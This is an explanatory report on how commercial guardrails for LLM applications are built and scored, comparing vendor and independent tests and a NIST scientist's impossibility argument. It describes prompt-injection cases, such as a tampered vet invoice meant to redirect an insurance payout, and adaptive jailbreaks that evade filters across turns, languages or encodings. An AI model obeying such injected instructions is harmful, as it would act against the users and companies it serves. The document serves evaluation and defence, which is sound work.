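# Do enterprise guardrails for LLM applications hold up under independent security testing?

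## What enterprise guardrails do and how a test scores them

Companies build customer assistants, internal search tools and automated clerks on large language models (LLMs). The model receives its owner's instructions, the customer's question and the contents of any file it has to read as text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest, so text written by a stranger can change what it does. A guardrail is a filter outside the model that inspects prompts, retrieved content, tool calls or answers and blocks, edits or flags them. Some vendors sell guardrails as AI firewalls. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* distinguishes guardrails, which a company can change without touching the model, from alignment, the training that shapes what a model will and won't do by default.

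The large cloud providers each sell a guardrail product. Microsoft has Prompt Shields, long known as Azure Prompt Shields and now part of the Microsoft Foundry platform. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, and Google Cloud has Model Armor. The network company Cisco sells AI Defense. The security company Check Point bought Lakera and renamed its product, Lakera Guard, which appears under its old name in many older tests. Check Point (2026) calls the product "Check Point AI Guardrails (Lakera Guard)" in a privacy data sheet, while *When AI Is the Attack Surface*, an article by Check Point's partner WWT, calls it AI Agent Security. According to Check Point's *AI Agent Security Early Access* (2026), AI Agent Security extends AI Guardrails with an inventory of a company's AI agents and a risk rating for each, so AI Guardrails is the closest match to the filter in those older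 tests. Check Point's *AI Guardrails* describes daily updates, so the current filter is not quite the one tested, and any published score applies to the version on sale on the day of the test.

### One request through an insurance assistant

*Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, 2026) uses the example of an insurance company's assistant that answers policy questions, looks up records and updates them for customers. Suppose a customer of such a company writes that her dog has broken its leg, asks whether her policy covers the vet's bill, and attaches the invoice.

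The application sends her message to an input filter before the model receives it. In Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, the filter inspects the prompt, and then the prompt or a cleaned version of it goes to the model. Model Armor only returns a verdict. The service that called it has to do the blocking, so if the insurer's developers implement that step incorrectly, a prompt that Model Armor correctly flagged can still reach the model.

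Next the application collects the policy wording, the customer's claims history and the text of the invoice for the model. Unlike the policy, the invoice was written outside the insurer, by a veterinary practice, and a fraudster could have altered it. Microsoft runs a separate check on outside material such as documents, emails and web pages, whether the user submits it or a tool returns it. Its Spotlighting option, off by default, re-encodes a document so that the model treats it as less trustworthy than the user's own words. Spotlighting doesn't classify documents as attacks or non-attacks, so it can't be given a detection score. A tester can only check whether the model is misled less often with Spotlighting on.

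The model now has the question and the documents. It may write an answer or request a tool call, in which the application runs a function such as opening a claim or sending an email. A guardrail can inspect that request before the function runs. Check Point's *Policies* gives an example configuration that screens tool responses for hidden instructions, screens tool calls for data leaks and for actions outside the agent's mandate, and blocks any tool not on an approved list. Cisco also places guardrails between agents and their tools.

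An output filter checks the finished answer for another customer's details, harmful content and suspicious links before the customer reads it. Google Cloud advises configuring the filters for prompts and answers separately because the risks differ.

A few guardrails work inside the model while it computes. In *SoK*, a survey and test of defences against jailbreaks, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) sort guardrails by whether they act before, during or after the model's processing, and note whether each needs access to the model's internals. An insurer that rents a closed model over the internet has no such access, so it can buy only filters on the text going in and coming out.

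All of these checks can be set to log detections without acting on them. Google Cloud calls this setting "inspect only", Microsoft calls it "annotate", and Check Point calls it "Detect". In Check Point's Detect mode, the main result field always reads "not flagged", whatever the detectors found, so a tester who read only that field would record a recall of zero for a working filter. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns that, under two of the commands developers use to call a model, the filter for prompt attacks ignores user text unless the developer has marked it with special tags. Omitting the tags can invalidate a test or leave a live application unprotected.

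### What the filters are looking for

Direct prompt injection is text a user types to override the instructions the application's owner gave the model. In AWS's example, a user gets a bank's assistant to act as a chef and explain how to bake a pizza. This counts as an injection even though the recipe is harmless, because the user has overridden the bank's instructions.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into content the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output. The user is usually innocent and may be the victim. Possible effects include theft of the user's data and unintended actions taken with the user's credentials (Microsoft, 2025).

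A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce content that its rules forbid, such as instructions for a crime. Data leakage occurs when confidential or personal data is exposed through a prompt, an answer or an action the model takes. It can happen without an attacker, as when a customer pastes her card number into the chat.

Vendors define jailbreaks and prompt injection differently. Microsoft's *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* counts jailbreak attempts as a form of direct prompt injection. AWS separates the two and adds a third category, attempts to extract the owner's hidden instructions, which only its Standard tier detects. Google Cloud also defines them separately but covers both with a single filter. Two reports on "prompt injection" may therefore be based on quite different sets of attacks, so a buyer has to check which attacks each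 one used before comparing the percentages.

A filter that does well on one kind of attack can do badly on another. Jailbreaks often mention their subject, since someone who wants instructions for a weapon generally has to refer to the weapon, if only in disguised terms. Injected instructions may be entirely ordinary. Microsoft's example of a document attack is a sentence asking for a post on the company blog. This would be a normal request from the head of communications and is an attack only because it comes from an outside file, so a classifier that judges wording alone has little to go on. AWS describes the reverse problem, in which an owner's legitimate instructions ("you are a banking assistant") read so much like an attacker's that the filter needs tags to tell them apart. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) presents the Standard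 tier's internal distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection as an improvement.

A guardrail's position also limits what it can catch. A filter on the user's prompt never receives the invoice, so it cannot catch an attack there, however well it detects jailbreaks. Some filters also don't examine the whole conversation. Google's Model Armor judges each prompt and each answer without the history, so it may miss jailbreaks that spread a forbidden request over many harmless-looking turns. For this reason, Wang and colleagues classify guardrails by whether they examine single words, whole messages or entire sessions. Model Armor also does not decode encoded text, while Microsoft lists encoding among the classes of attack that Prompt Shields recognises. A test set with many encoded prompts would therefore put Model Armor at a disadvantage that a test set in plain language would not reveal.

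### Four kinds of check

Most commercial guardrails rely in part on trained classifiers. The vendor trains a model to tell attacks from ordinary text, using examples of both. For each new input, the classifier computes a confidence that the text is an attack, and the guardrail flags the input if that confidence exceeds a threshold. Prompt Shields works this way, and Microsoft's *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks* describes it as a fine-tuned model, meaning an existing model with extra training for one task. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that the content filters in Bedrock Guardrails also sort text by confidence.

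Customers can usually adjust the threshold, but vendors label the settings differently. On Google Cloud's Model Armor, "High" is the most lenient setting, at which the filter flags only near-certain violations. Google Cloud advises most customers to start the injection and jailbreak filter at the middle level. On Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, "High" means the most filtering. Check Point's levels run from L1, which is lenient, to L4, which it labels "paranoid" and sets as the default. A test that runs every product at its default setting, or every product on "High", may therefore be comparing a strict filter with a lax one.

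A guardrail can also use a second language model as a judge, giving it the text and a description of what the policy forbids and asking for a decision. Unlike a list of patterns, the judge can take meaning and context into account, but running another language model on every message generally adds delay and expense. Vendors rarely say exactly how much their guardrails rely on such a judge. Check Point reports using a combination of machine learning, language models and rules, and Google Cloud says *Model Armor* uses a mixture of rules, machine-learning models and "AI reasoning models".

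Guardrails still rely heavily on pattern matching, an older technique, to detect personal data. A card number has a known length and format, so a regular expression, which is a formal description of a pattern of characters, can find it. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes pairing customer-written regular expressions with a statistical detector for things like addresses and dates of birth. Coverage depends on which types of data are on the list. Model Armor's basic mode detects six: credit card numbers, US social security numbers, financial account numbers, US taxpayer numbers, and two sorts of Google Cloud credential. Dutch identity numbers are not included, so a Dutch insurer would have to set up the advanced mode to detect them. Pattern matching also cannot detect a confidential fact in plain words, such as a sentence about a customer's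 illness.

The last kind of check enforces rules that the customer defines. AWS lets a company describe "denied topics" and list exact words to block, such as a competitor's name. Check Point converts a plain-language description into a mix of rules that match patterns and rules that match meaning. Such rules are harder to write than they sound. In Cisco's example, a bank's assistant should explain how an American 401(k) pension plan works but may not be allowed to tell a customer whether to move her savings into index funds. Sendín describes a similar problem for the insurer. A customer who reports that her dog has broken a leg may be asking about her cover or seeking veterinary advice, and the assistant should perhaps answer only the first. An outside test cannot determine whether a filter separates allowed from forbidden answers correctly in these cases, because each company decides for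 itself what to allow.

### From four outcomes to a score

In a test, any guardrail gives a yes or a no for each input, and the tester already knows which inputs are attacks, so there are four possible outcomes. An invented example has 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks and 900 are legitimate, and a guardrail set to a fairly strict threshold.

| | Guardrail flags it | Guardrail lets it pass | Total |
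|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 80 (true positives, TP) | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 100 |
| Legitimate prompt | 45 (false positives, FP) | 855 (true negatives, TN) | 900 |

Recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of attacks that the guardrail flags:

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 80 / 100 = 80%

The false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that it wrongly flags:

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 45 / 900 = 5%

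Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks:

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 80 / 125 = 64%

F1 combines precision and recall in one figure, their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / 1.44 = 0.71

People easily confuse the false positive rate with precision. In this example, the guardrail blocks only one in twenty legitimate customers, yet more than a third of its alarms are false. Precision also depends on how many attacks are in the test set, and it falls sharply when attacks are rare, as they are in most real traffic.

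Now let the insurer relax the threshold. Suppose the guardrail then flags 60 of the attacks and only 9 of the legitimate prompts.

| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 1% |
| Precision | 64% | 87% |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

F1 has hardly changed, but the insurer's filter now misses 40 attacks instead of 20 and wrongly flags 9 customers instead of 45. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed attack does compared with an annoyed customer, and F1 doesn't account for either. It also ignores true negatives, so the 855 customers whom the strict filter correctly let through have no effect on it. Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is an even worse guide, because a filter that never flagged anything would score 90% on this set.

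Each threshold setting produces a recall and a false positive rate, and this pair is called the operating point. A curve showing the operating point at every setting gives a fuller picture, because a buyer can find the false positive rate the business can tolerate and read off the recall at that rate. Cisco publishes such curves for its own product, one per language.

Wang and colleagues also measure the delay a guardrail adds, which is the average response time with the guardrail minus the average without it, and the extra GPU memory it uses.

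### A missed attack is not yet a successful one

Recall measures the share of attacks that the filter catches, but the insurer cares about whether anyone got the assistant to do harm. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach their goal in the application, and it can be far lower than the share that pass the filter.

Wang and colleagues report how often attacks pass the guardrail separately from how often they succeed. Their "pass guardrail rate" is the share of attacks that the filter classifies as safe, which for an input filter is 100% minus recall. An attack counts as a success only if the guardrail allows the exchange and a separate classifier, the judge, finds that the model's response meets the attacker's harmful goal.

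In the invented example, 20 attacks got past the strict input filter, which has a recall of 80%. If the model refuses 14 of them and the output filter stops one more, five reach their goal, and the attack success rate is 5%. Suppose a second system has a much better input filter, with a recall of 95%, but its model refuses nothing and it has no output filter. Five attacks get past the input filter and all five succeed, so the attack success rate is again 5%. Anyone who saw only that rate would judge the two input filters equal.

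Unit 42 ran the same language model behind all three cloud platforms it compared, because a model that refused more often could have made a weak filter look strong. The model's refusals still affected the results for the output filters, which caught very little. Unit 42 explains that in many cases the model had already declined, so the filter had only a refusal to inspect. The low number of catches is therefore weak evidence of how the output filters would perform with a more compliant model.

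When an assistant can take actions, the judge must check those actions as well as the text of the answer. If a hidden instruction in the vet's invoice is meant to change the bank account for a payout, the attack has succeeded when the account number changes, even if the reply to the customer looks harmless.

### Who runs the test

A guardrail's score depends on the tester's choice of prompts, settings and definition of an attack. Four kinds of tester make these choices, and their interests differ.

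Vendors run some of these tests themselves. Cisco reports F1 scores for AI Defense in nine languages, from 0.796 in Arabic to 0.860 in Portuguese, and credits the narrow range to a single precise specification of what counts as an attack. Vendors know their products and can test them on a scale that few outsiders can match. But if the test's labels follow the same specification as the filter, the score mainly measures how closely the filter follows the vendor's own definitions, and customers who define attacks differently may get different results.

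A competitor has the opposite interest. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells products for protecting AI systems and advertises them in the same article that reports gaps in other companies' guardrails. Unit 42 withheld the names of the three platforms to keep the comparison impartial. This spares the rivals some embarrassment, but buyers cannot use the result to choose between the platforms, and the platforms' owners cannot easily dispute it.

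In a commissioned test, a vendor pays an outside laboratory to run the test. Even if the laboratory measures carefully, the vendor can have a say in which rivals to include, which attacks to try and whether to publish the results. Readers of a published report cannot see the tests that were never published.

The remaining kind of tester is one that no vendor pays. Wang and colleagues work at two universities, in Hong Kong and Beijing. Sendín works at ML6, a company that builds AI systems for clients, and he compared products from AWS, Microsoft, Cisco and Google. Even these testers are seldom completely separate from the vendors. Sendín's biography mentions industry collaborations with Cisco, whose product had the best F1 score in his comparison. This isn't evidence that Cisco influenced the result, but it is relevant when weighing the ranking.

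A non-commissioned test is one that no vendor of a tested product ordered or paid for. Such a test is not necessarily independent, because a competitor could run it on other companies' filters, leave out its own, and benefit when those filters fail.

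## Three answers to whether guardrails work

Nearly everyone in the dispute over whether guardrails work has a product or service to sell. Guardrail vendors say their products stop almost all attacks. Companies paid to attack guardrails reply that such success rates create false confidence. Others, including a US government scientist and several of the same vendors, say that a guardrail is one layer of an application's security and that buyers have to measure what it adds in each deployment.

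### Most misuse is ordinary

F5, which sells products for running and protecting business applications, bought the AI security company CalypsoAI. It then released F5 AI Guardrails, which filters prompts, answers and tool calls, and F5 AI Red Team, which attacks a customer's systems to find weaknesses.

According to F5's *Govern your AI present and anticipate your AI future* (2025), the everyday risks that security teams worry about most come from well-meaning users, overconfident models and missing controls. Suppose a claims handler at an insurer pastes a customer's medical letter into a public chatbot to get a summary. She isn't trying to evade any controls, so a filter that recognises medical details has a good chance of stopping her. In F5's own research, 71% of security professionals were most concerned about internal misuse or the model's behaviour. That figure measures concern, though,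 and teams tend to worry about the problems they notice, so it may understate the risk from skilled attackers, who try to avoid detection.

On this view, most attackers are unoriginal too. NeuralTrust sells small multilingual classifiers that screen text for jailbreaks, hidden instructions, abuse and sensitive topics. Its jailbreak filter, which by its own figures catches 92% of attempts, does best on the attacks that NeuralTrust calls the most common, such as attempts to override the owner's instructions. F5 (2026) similarly says that its product, which scored 98.36% in a commissioned test, did best in the categories with the most real-world misuse. Neither company gives counts from live traffic to show which attacks are common. The claim is still plausible, because copying a published jailbreak takes much less time and skill than inventing one.

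The vendors' other argument is that filters are quick to run and to update. Classifying a message takes far less work than composing an answer, so a filter can check it without keeping the customer waiting. According to F5's *Model Guardrails Aren't Enough* (2025), a model's built-in limits often need retraining or reconfiguring before they can handle a new attack. An insurer that rents its model has to wait for the provider to do that, whereas a filter vendor can update its filter for every customer at once, whichever model they use. F5 adds more than 10,000 attack prompts a month to its testing product and says it turns the findings into active filters without waiting for a quarterly review or a patch.

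NeuralTrust describes its update process in more detail. A language model re-examines the filter's decisions on live traffic to find mistakes. Software groups the mistakes by type, and NeuralTrust generates new training examples of each type so it doesn't have to store what customers wrote. It then retrains the classifier and releases the new version only if it beats the old one on a benchmark. In one case, this cut wrong flags on short transactional messages from about 5% to zero.

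That example concerns false alarms, which are easier to find than missed attacks. Customers complain when a filter blocks them, but an attacker who gets through has no reason to report it. The loop relies on the reviewing model to spot missed attacks, so an attack that fools both the filter and the reviewer never becomes a training example. Fast updates therefore help most against attacks that someone has already recognised, which works well if most misuse is ordinary.

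### A good score can give false assurance

Mindgard sells security testing for AI systems. It grew out of research at Lancaster University, where its founder, Peter Garraghan, is a professor of computer science. In May 2026 it launched GuardBuster, a service that attacks a customer's guardrails and reports where they fail.

In the announcement, Mindgard (2026) objects to how vendors produce their scores. Vendors build and benchmark most guardrails in the laboratory, often against familiar prompts. This is a static test, which uses a fixed list of prompts written without regard to the guardrail being tested. When a filter blocks real attackers, they learn from the refusal and try again, perhaps in another language, in a different context or in fragments spread over several messages. An attack revised based on how the guardrail responds is an adaptive attack. Garraghan claims that guardrails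 that do well on known benchmarks fail against adaptive attacks.

The high score may then cause harm itself. Mindgard warns of "an unwarranted assurance of reduced risk while significant exposure remains". An insurer that trusts its filter might let the assistant pay small claims without human approval, which it would never have risked without a filter. Even if the filter stops many attacks, the insurer could be more exposed than before.

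F5 and Mindgard could both be right about the same filter. In a hypothetical example, an insurer's filter faces 10,000 attempts at misuse in a year. It stops 99% of the 9,900 that come from careless staff and people copying old jailbreaks, and 20% of the other 100, which come from people who study the filter and revise their attacks.

| | Attempts | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary misuse | 9,900 | 9,801 | 99 |
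| Adaptive attacks | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,821 | 179 |

Recall over the whole year is 98.2%. But the adaptive attackers, who made 1% of attempts, account for almost half of the attacks that got through. They probably also caused most of the damage, since they wanted something specific and were willing to work for it.

Mindgard's interest is the opposite of F5's, since it gains customers when buyers doubt their guardrails. In its announcement, Mindgard says its research has confirmed "major blind spots" but gives no detection rates. It also advises customers to test continuously, which would bring it repeat business. Still, it calls guardrails important and presents GuardBuster as a complement to whichever one the customer has. F5 sells a testing product as well as a filter, so the two companies' businesses partly overlap.

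A professional attacker paid to break a guardrail will usually succeed. A buyer therefore learns little from hearing that a guardrail failed without also knowing how many tries the attacker needed, how skilled the attacker was and what the attacker knew about the product.

### Vassilev's proof that some prompt gets through

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, so the attacker can always win in principle. The peer-reviewed magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026. NIST is a public body and sells no guardrails.

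The argument adapts a theorem published in 1931 by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements without a proof. Vassilev uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. The argument requires four premises.

- The organisation has a policy that forbids some prompts and allows the rest.
- The guardrail is a computation, which Vassilev calls a checker. Given a statement and a proposed proof, it accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is sound.
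- Prompts can be of any length.
- There are infinitely many forbidden prompts. If there were only finitely many, one of them would be the longest, and an attacker could lengthen it by adding harmless text that leaves the request intact.

For any number n, we can consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits". A prompt that repeats one word a million times has a short program, because the program can specify just the word and the number of repetitions. A random jumble of letters has no program much shorter than itself. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since infinitely many prompts are forbidden, the statement must be true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

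Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for at least one forbidden prompt. Then a program could search all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, in order of length, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. This program is short, since most of it stays the same whatever n is and writing n takes only about log₂ n bits. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is one million, the whole program is about 10,020 bits long. It would output a prompt that, according to the checker, no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm the statement for any forbidden prompt, although the statement is true of infinitely many of them.

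Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but that goes further than the proof. The checker cannot confirm a certain fact about the length of programs, and a guardrail doesn't need that fact to block a prompt. A filter that blocked every prompt would follow a single finite rule and stop every attack. It would also be useless, so the argument depends on an unstated premise that the guardrail must let legitimate requests through.

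Two related papers include that premise. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a guardrail that decides which programs an AI agent may run. The guardrail is sound if it blocks every dangerous program and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones. The paper proves that no algorithm can be both, although a guardrail can be sound by blocking everything or complete by blocking nothing. In testing terms, no such guardrail can have 100% recall and a false positive rate of zero over all possible programs.

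In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) require their filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability, which rules out a filter that rejects everything. Under a standard kind of cryptographic assumption, they construct a language model that can uncover an instruction hidden in a prompt only by doing a long computation. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't complete that computation, so it can't distinguish the harmful prompt from an innocent one. The filter therefore fails because it is fast, a property that F5 and NeuralTrust present as an advantage. Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived. Their theorem shows that such models can exist, but leaves open whether the model behind an insurer's assistant is one of them.

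How well a guardrail works also depends on the kind of policy it enforces. Pattern matching can perfectly enforce a rule against sixteen-digit numbers, but rules about meaning are harder to enforce. Vassilev points out that a request to explain how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief, and the words may not reveal which. This argument from the ambiguity of language doesn't depend on Gödel, and it may be more convincing to anyone buying a filter than the part of his article that does.

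Real models accept only a limited amount of text, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev gives a second theorem for this case. A complete list of forbidden prompts would now be a perfect filter, but there are too many possible prompts to check. Vassilev estimates that the Earth doesn't have the resources to test every string that fits within a model's input limit, and any real policy has far fewer rules than there are possible attacks.

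Even if the whole argument is correct, it shows only that a successful prompt exists. Vassilev notes that the proof gives attackers no method for finding one. The proof also does not distinguish a filter that fails on one attack in three from one that fails on one in a billion, although an insurer's payouts depend on that difference. Vassilev adds that each update makes the attacker's task harder, because prompts that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones, a point F5 and NeuralTrust could cite in their favour.

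### One layer, measured where it runs

Vassilev's practical conclusion is milder than his theorem. According to a June 2026 NIST statement describing his approach, testers should search constantly for new adversarial prompts, developers should update the guardrails against what the testers find, and the organisation should limit the damage and recover quickly when an exploit succeeds. The aim is "to reach a state where the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

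This answer judges a guardrail by whether breaking it costs more than the attacker stands to gain, rather than by whether anyone can break it. Suppose a fraudster can gain €5,000 by getting an insurer's assistant to redirect a payout. Without a filter, finding a prompt that works costs him €200 in time and computing. A well-maintained filter raises that cost to €6,000, so the fraud is no longer profitable.

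Much of the result depends on things other than the filter. If ten insurers run the same filter in the same way, one exploit could earn the fraudster €50,000, and the €6,000 becomes a good investment. Vassilev describes this pattern in ordinary software, where attackers who find an unknown flaw in one company's system soon use it against others that share it. Fast updates shorten the time in which an exploit can be reused. The insurer can also reduce the fraudster's gain. If staff have to confirm every change of bank account by telephone, redirecting a payout through the assistant earns nothing, even though the filter's recall is unchanged.

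Vassilev's target is also stricter than it may look. An attacker with ordinary motives stops when the expected gain falls below the cost, but a state's intelligence service may spend far more than any payout. He notes that finding unknown flaws in traditional software has often taken a state's resources, and he fears that plain-language attacks are easier to find.

Several companies view a guardrail as one layer among others. F5's *Setting the standard* (2026) presents a two-part paper by the testing firm NSS Labs, which treats AI security as a matter of the whole system and its governance. F5, AWS and Microsoft collaborated on the paper. The half for buyers, *AI security beyond the model*, finds that most organisations lack a reliable way to judge vendors' claims. Check Point's *AI Security Is Never Finished* calls a passing test useful evidence, but only for one system, one configuration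 and one moment, because models, prompts, data sources and tools keep changing. Mindgard's *GuardBuster* describes a service that tests a guardrail inside the customer's own environment, with the tools, permissions and data flows it has to protect.

Kang and Kim (2026) note in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that the safety of a program is a claim that no exploit exists. A single working exploit refutes that claim, but no finite list of passed tests can establish it. A test in the insurer's own system improves on a laboratory benchmark because it covers the documents, tools and permissions that an attacker would meet there, but it still covers only the attacks that the testers tried.

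A weakness of the layered view, which its supporters seldom mention, is that a vendor whose filter missed an attack can always reply that the filter was only one layer. That reply is fair only if someone has measured what the layer contributes. Measuring this takes time and skilled people, and a small firm choosing between five products can't run a full attack on each. It will have to draw up a shortlist from published scores, so the quality of those scores matters even to people who think the real test comes later.

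### Where the answers part

The sharpest disagreement is over who does the testing. In *Setting the standard*, F5 complained that the industry had no broadly accepted, rigorous way to check whether AI security controls work. Five days later it announced the result of a test it had engaged SecureIQLab to run. F5 says it did not help design or run the test, and regards the result as independent. Mindgard distrusts any test scenario that a vendor may have influenced. It sells its own GuardBuster test to buyers of guardrails. When an insurer orders one, for example, no vendor has commissioned the test, but Mindgard still profits from finding fault. NeuralTrust ran its own comparison with its rivals and acknowledges a "home-field advantage".

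F5's headline score measures only the share of attacks blocked, so a filter that blocked everyone would get a perfect score. Mindgard's announcement lists many ways to attack a filter but also doesn't measure how many legitimate users it blocks. NeuralTrust does publish false positive rates, and the impossibility results show why any claim about recall should include them.

The vendors assume the attacker is a careless employee or someone with a list of old jailbreaks, while Mindgard assumes a person who keeps trying. Two kinds of evidence would narrow the gap. One is a count of real incidents, sorted by how much skill each required. The other is a test that reports the attacker's budget, in attempts or hours, alongside the result. Vassilev's economic aim requires the second kind, because nobody can tell whether an exploit costs more than attackers can spend until someone has estimated the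 cost of finding one.

The last difference is over what to judge. F5 and NeuralTrust score the filter. Vassilev's emphasis on limiting damage implies judging the whole application, and Mindgard offers to test the filter where it is deployed. An insurer might reasonably accept a mediocre filter for an assistant that only explains opening hours but refuse a far better one for an assistant that can move money.

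## What outside comparisons of commercial filters found

Since 2025, at least five groups that sell none of the products they tested have compared commercial guardrails. Their results do not produce a consistent ranking. Amazon's filter did best at blocking attacks in one comparison and worst in another, and Lakera Guard's recall ranged from 50% to 96%. Much of this disagreement comes from the prompts and settings each group chose.

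Sendín compared the filters of AWS, Microsoft, Cisco and Google. Unit 42, whose parent company Palo Alto Networks sells rival products, tested three cloud platforms. In 2025, the consulting firm Wavestone tested nine products for its *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, though two of them, Guardrails AI and LLM Guard, appear in the results but not in its list of products. Palit and Woods (2025), at the University of Edinburgh, tested seven tools in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) scored 33 systems, mostly open classifiers and general-purpose language models. None of the three researchers works for a guardrail vendor, and the UK's AI Security Institute gave the project a grant.

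| Comparison | Commercial filters | Prompts | Share that are attacks | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sendín | AWS, Azure, Cisco, Google | about 80,000 | 37% | default or near-default |
| Wavestone | AWS, Azure, Google, Lakera | not given | about a third | default |
| Palit and Woods | Azure, Lakera, Calypso | 500, plus a public set | 76% | not given |
| Unit 42 | three unnamed platforms | 1,123 | 11% | strictest |
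| Waibl and colleagues | Lakera and Azure, among others | about 24,000 | 21% to 90%, depending on the task | default for Lakera |

### Four filters on 80,000 Dutch prompts

Most public tests use English, so ML6 built its own set of prompts in Dutch. Its engineers based the prompts on their experience attacking AI systems and on how people write to business assistants, and varied the phrasing and intent. Most of the attacks are prompt injections or attempts to get around a policy.

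The table below shows Sendín's results. The last two columns convert his rates into counts for 1,000 prompts with the same mix (370 attacks and 630 legitimate prompts).

| Filter | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 | Attacks missed (of 370) | Legitimate prompts flagged (of 630) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 32.7% | 6.9% | 73.7% | 0.453 | 249 | 43 |
| Azure | 63.8% | 10.9% | 77.6% | 0.700 | 134 | 69 |
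| Cisco | 84.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% | 0.845 | 58 | 56 |
| Google | 84.6% | 15.5% | 76.3% | 0.802 | 57 | 98 |

An insurer that chose AWS over Cisco on these figures would avoid false alarms on 13 legitimate customers but let through 191 more attacks. Cisco and Google caught almost the same number of attacks, so Cisco's lead over Google comes almost entirely from raising fewer false alarms. Cisco beat Azure on both recall and false positives, so at these settings even a company that cares far more about annoyed customers than about missed attacks has no reason to prefer Azure. That might change at other settings, but Sendín reports only one operating point in each row.

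The Azure row combines Prompt Shields with Content Safety, Microsoft's filter for harmful material, so the figures can't show which of the two caused the false alarms.

The dataset's 80,000 prompts may amount to far fewer separate tests. If many of them are variations on a common pattern, a filter that misses the pattern will miss them all. ML6 also decided which prompts counted as attacks, and outsiders can't rerun the test because Sendín's article gives a few examples but not the full set. That makes the collaborations with Cisco listed in his biography a greater concern. However, Cisco's F1 of 0.845 falls within the range that Cisco reports for its own product.

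ML6 also timed the filters. Cisco processed the whole set in about 10 minutes (roughly 130 prompts a second), Azure in 30, Google in an hour and AWS in two hours (roughly 11 a second). Sendín warns that these times depend on the rate limits and other details of ML6's set-up. They also measure throughput rather than the delay on a single message, which is what a customer notices. Palit and Woods measured that delay at 0.07 seconds for Lakera Guard, 0.25 for Calypso's filter and 0.35 for Azure Prompt Shields.

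### Blocking everyone can win on F1

A filter that flagged every prompt in Sendín's set would catch all the attacks, so its recall would be 100%. Its precision would be 37%, because 37% of the prompts are attacks.

F1 = 2 × 0.37 × 1 / (0.37 + 1) = 0.54

AWS's filter had an F1 score of 0.453, which is lower than the score for blocking every customer. An insurer shouldn't choose a filter by F1 alone, because an assistant that blocks every customer can't answer any questions.

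A filter that flags every prompt has an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of prompts that are attacks. The next table gives this score for four of the test sets. The last column shows the F1 Cisco would have on each mix of prompts if its recall and false positive rate stayed at the values Sendín measured.

| Test set | Share that are attacks | F1 of a filter that flags everything | F1 at Cisco's recall and false positive rate |
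|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | 11% | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Wavestone | 33% | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Sendín | 37% | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Palit and Woods | 76% | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The filter in the last column behaves identically in every row, yet its F1 ranges from 0.66 to 0.90, so F1 scores from different comparisons can't be compared directly. The agreement between Sendín's figure for Cisco and Cisco's own also means less unless both test sets contained a similar share of attacks. The score would be even lower in live traffic, where attacks are rarer than in any of these sets.

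The problem is worst in the Edinburgh data, where blocking every prompt would score 0.86, higher than any of the guardrails scored. Palit and Woods also tried an ordinary language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, as a filter. It scored 0.90 but flagged 44% of the legitimate prompts, so they judged it unusable.

Wavestone chose F1 to give missed attacks and false alarms equal weight. In its test, Guardrails AI and NeMo Guardrails marked every prompt as malicious, while LLM Guard marked every prompt as harmless. With a third of the prompts malicious, a filter that blocks everything scores 0.50 and one that blocks nothing scores zero, even though only the second leaves the insurer with a working assistant. Such extreme results may also indicate a fault in the set-up, since LLM Guard caught 60% of the attacks in the Edinburgh test.

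Recall and the false positive rate don't change with the proportion of attacks in the set, so they are the safer figures to compare. They still depend on which attacks and legitimate prompts the tester chose.

### Amazon's filter, first and last

Wavestone recommends Amazon Bedrock Guardrails for critical applications because it was the best at blocking malicious prompts, but in Sendín's test it was the worst of the four by a wide margin.

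Wavestone doesn't state the recall of AWS's filter in its text, but it reports F1 scores above 0.80 for all three cloud filters. A filter with no false alarms needs a recall of 67% to reach that score, and one with false alarms needs more. AWS's filter must therefore have caught at least two-thirds of the attacks in Wavestone's test, compared with less than one-third in Sendín's.

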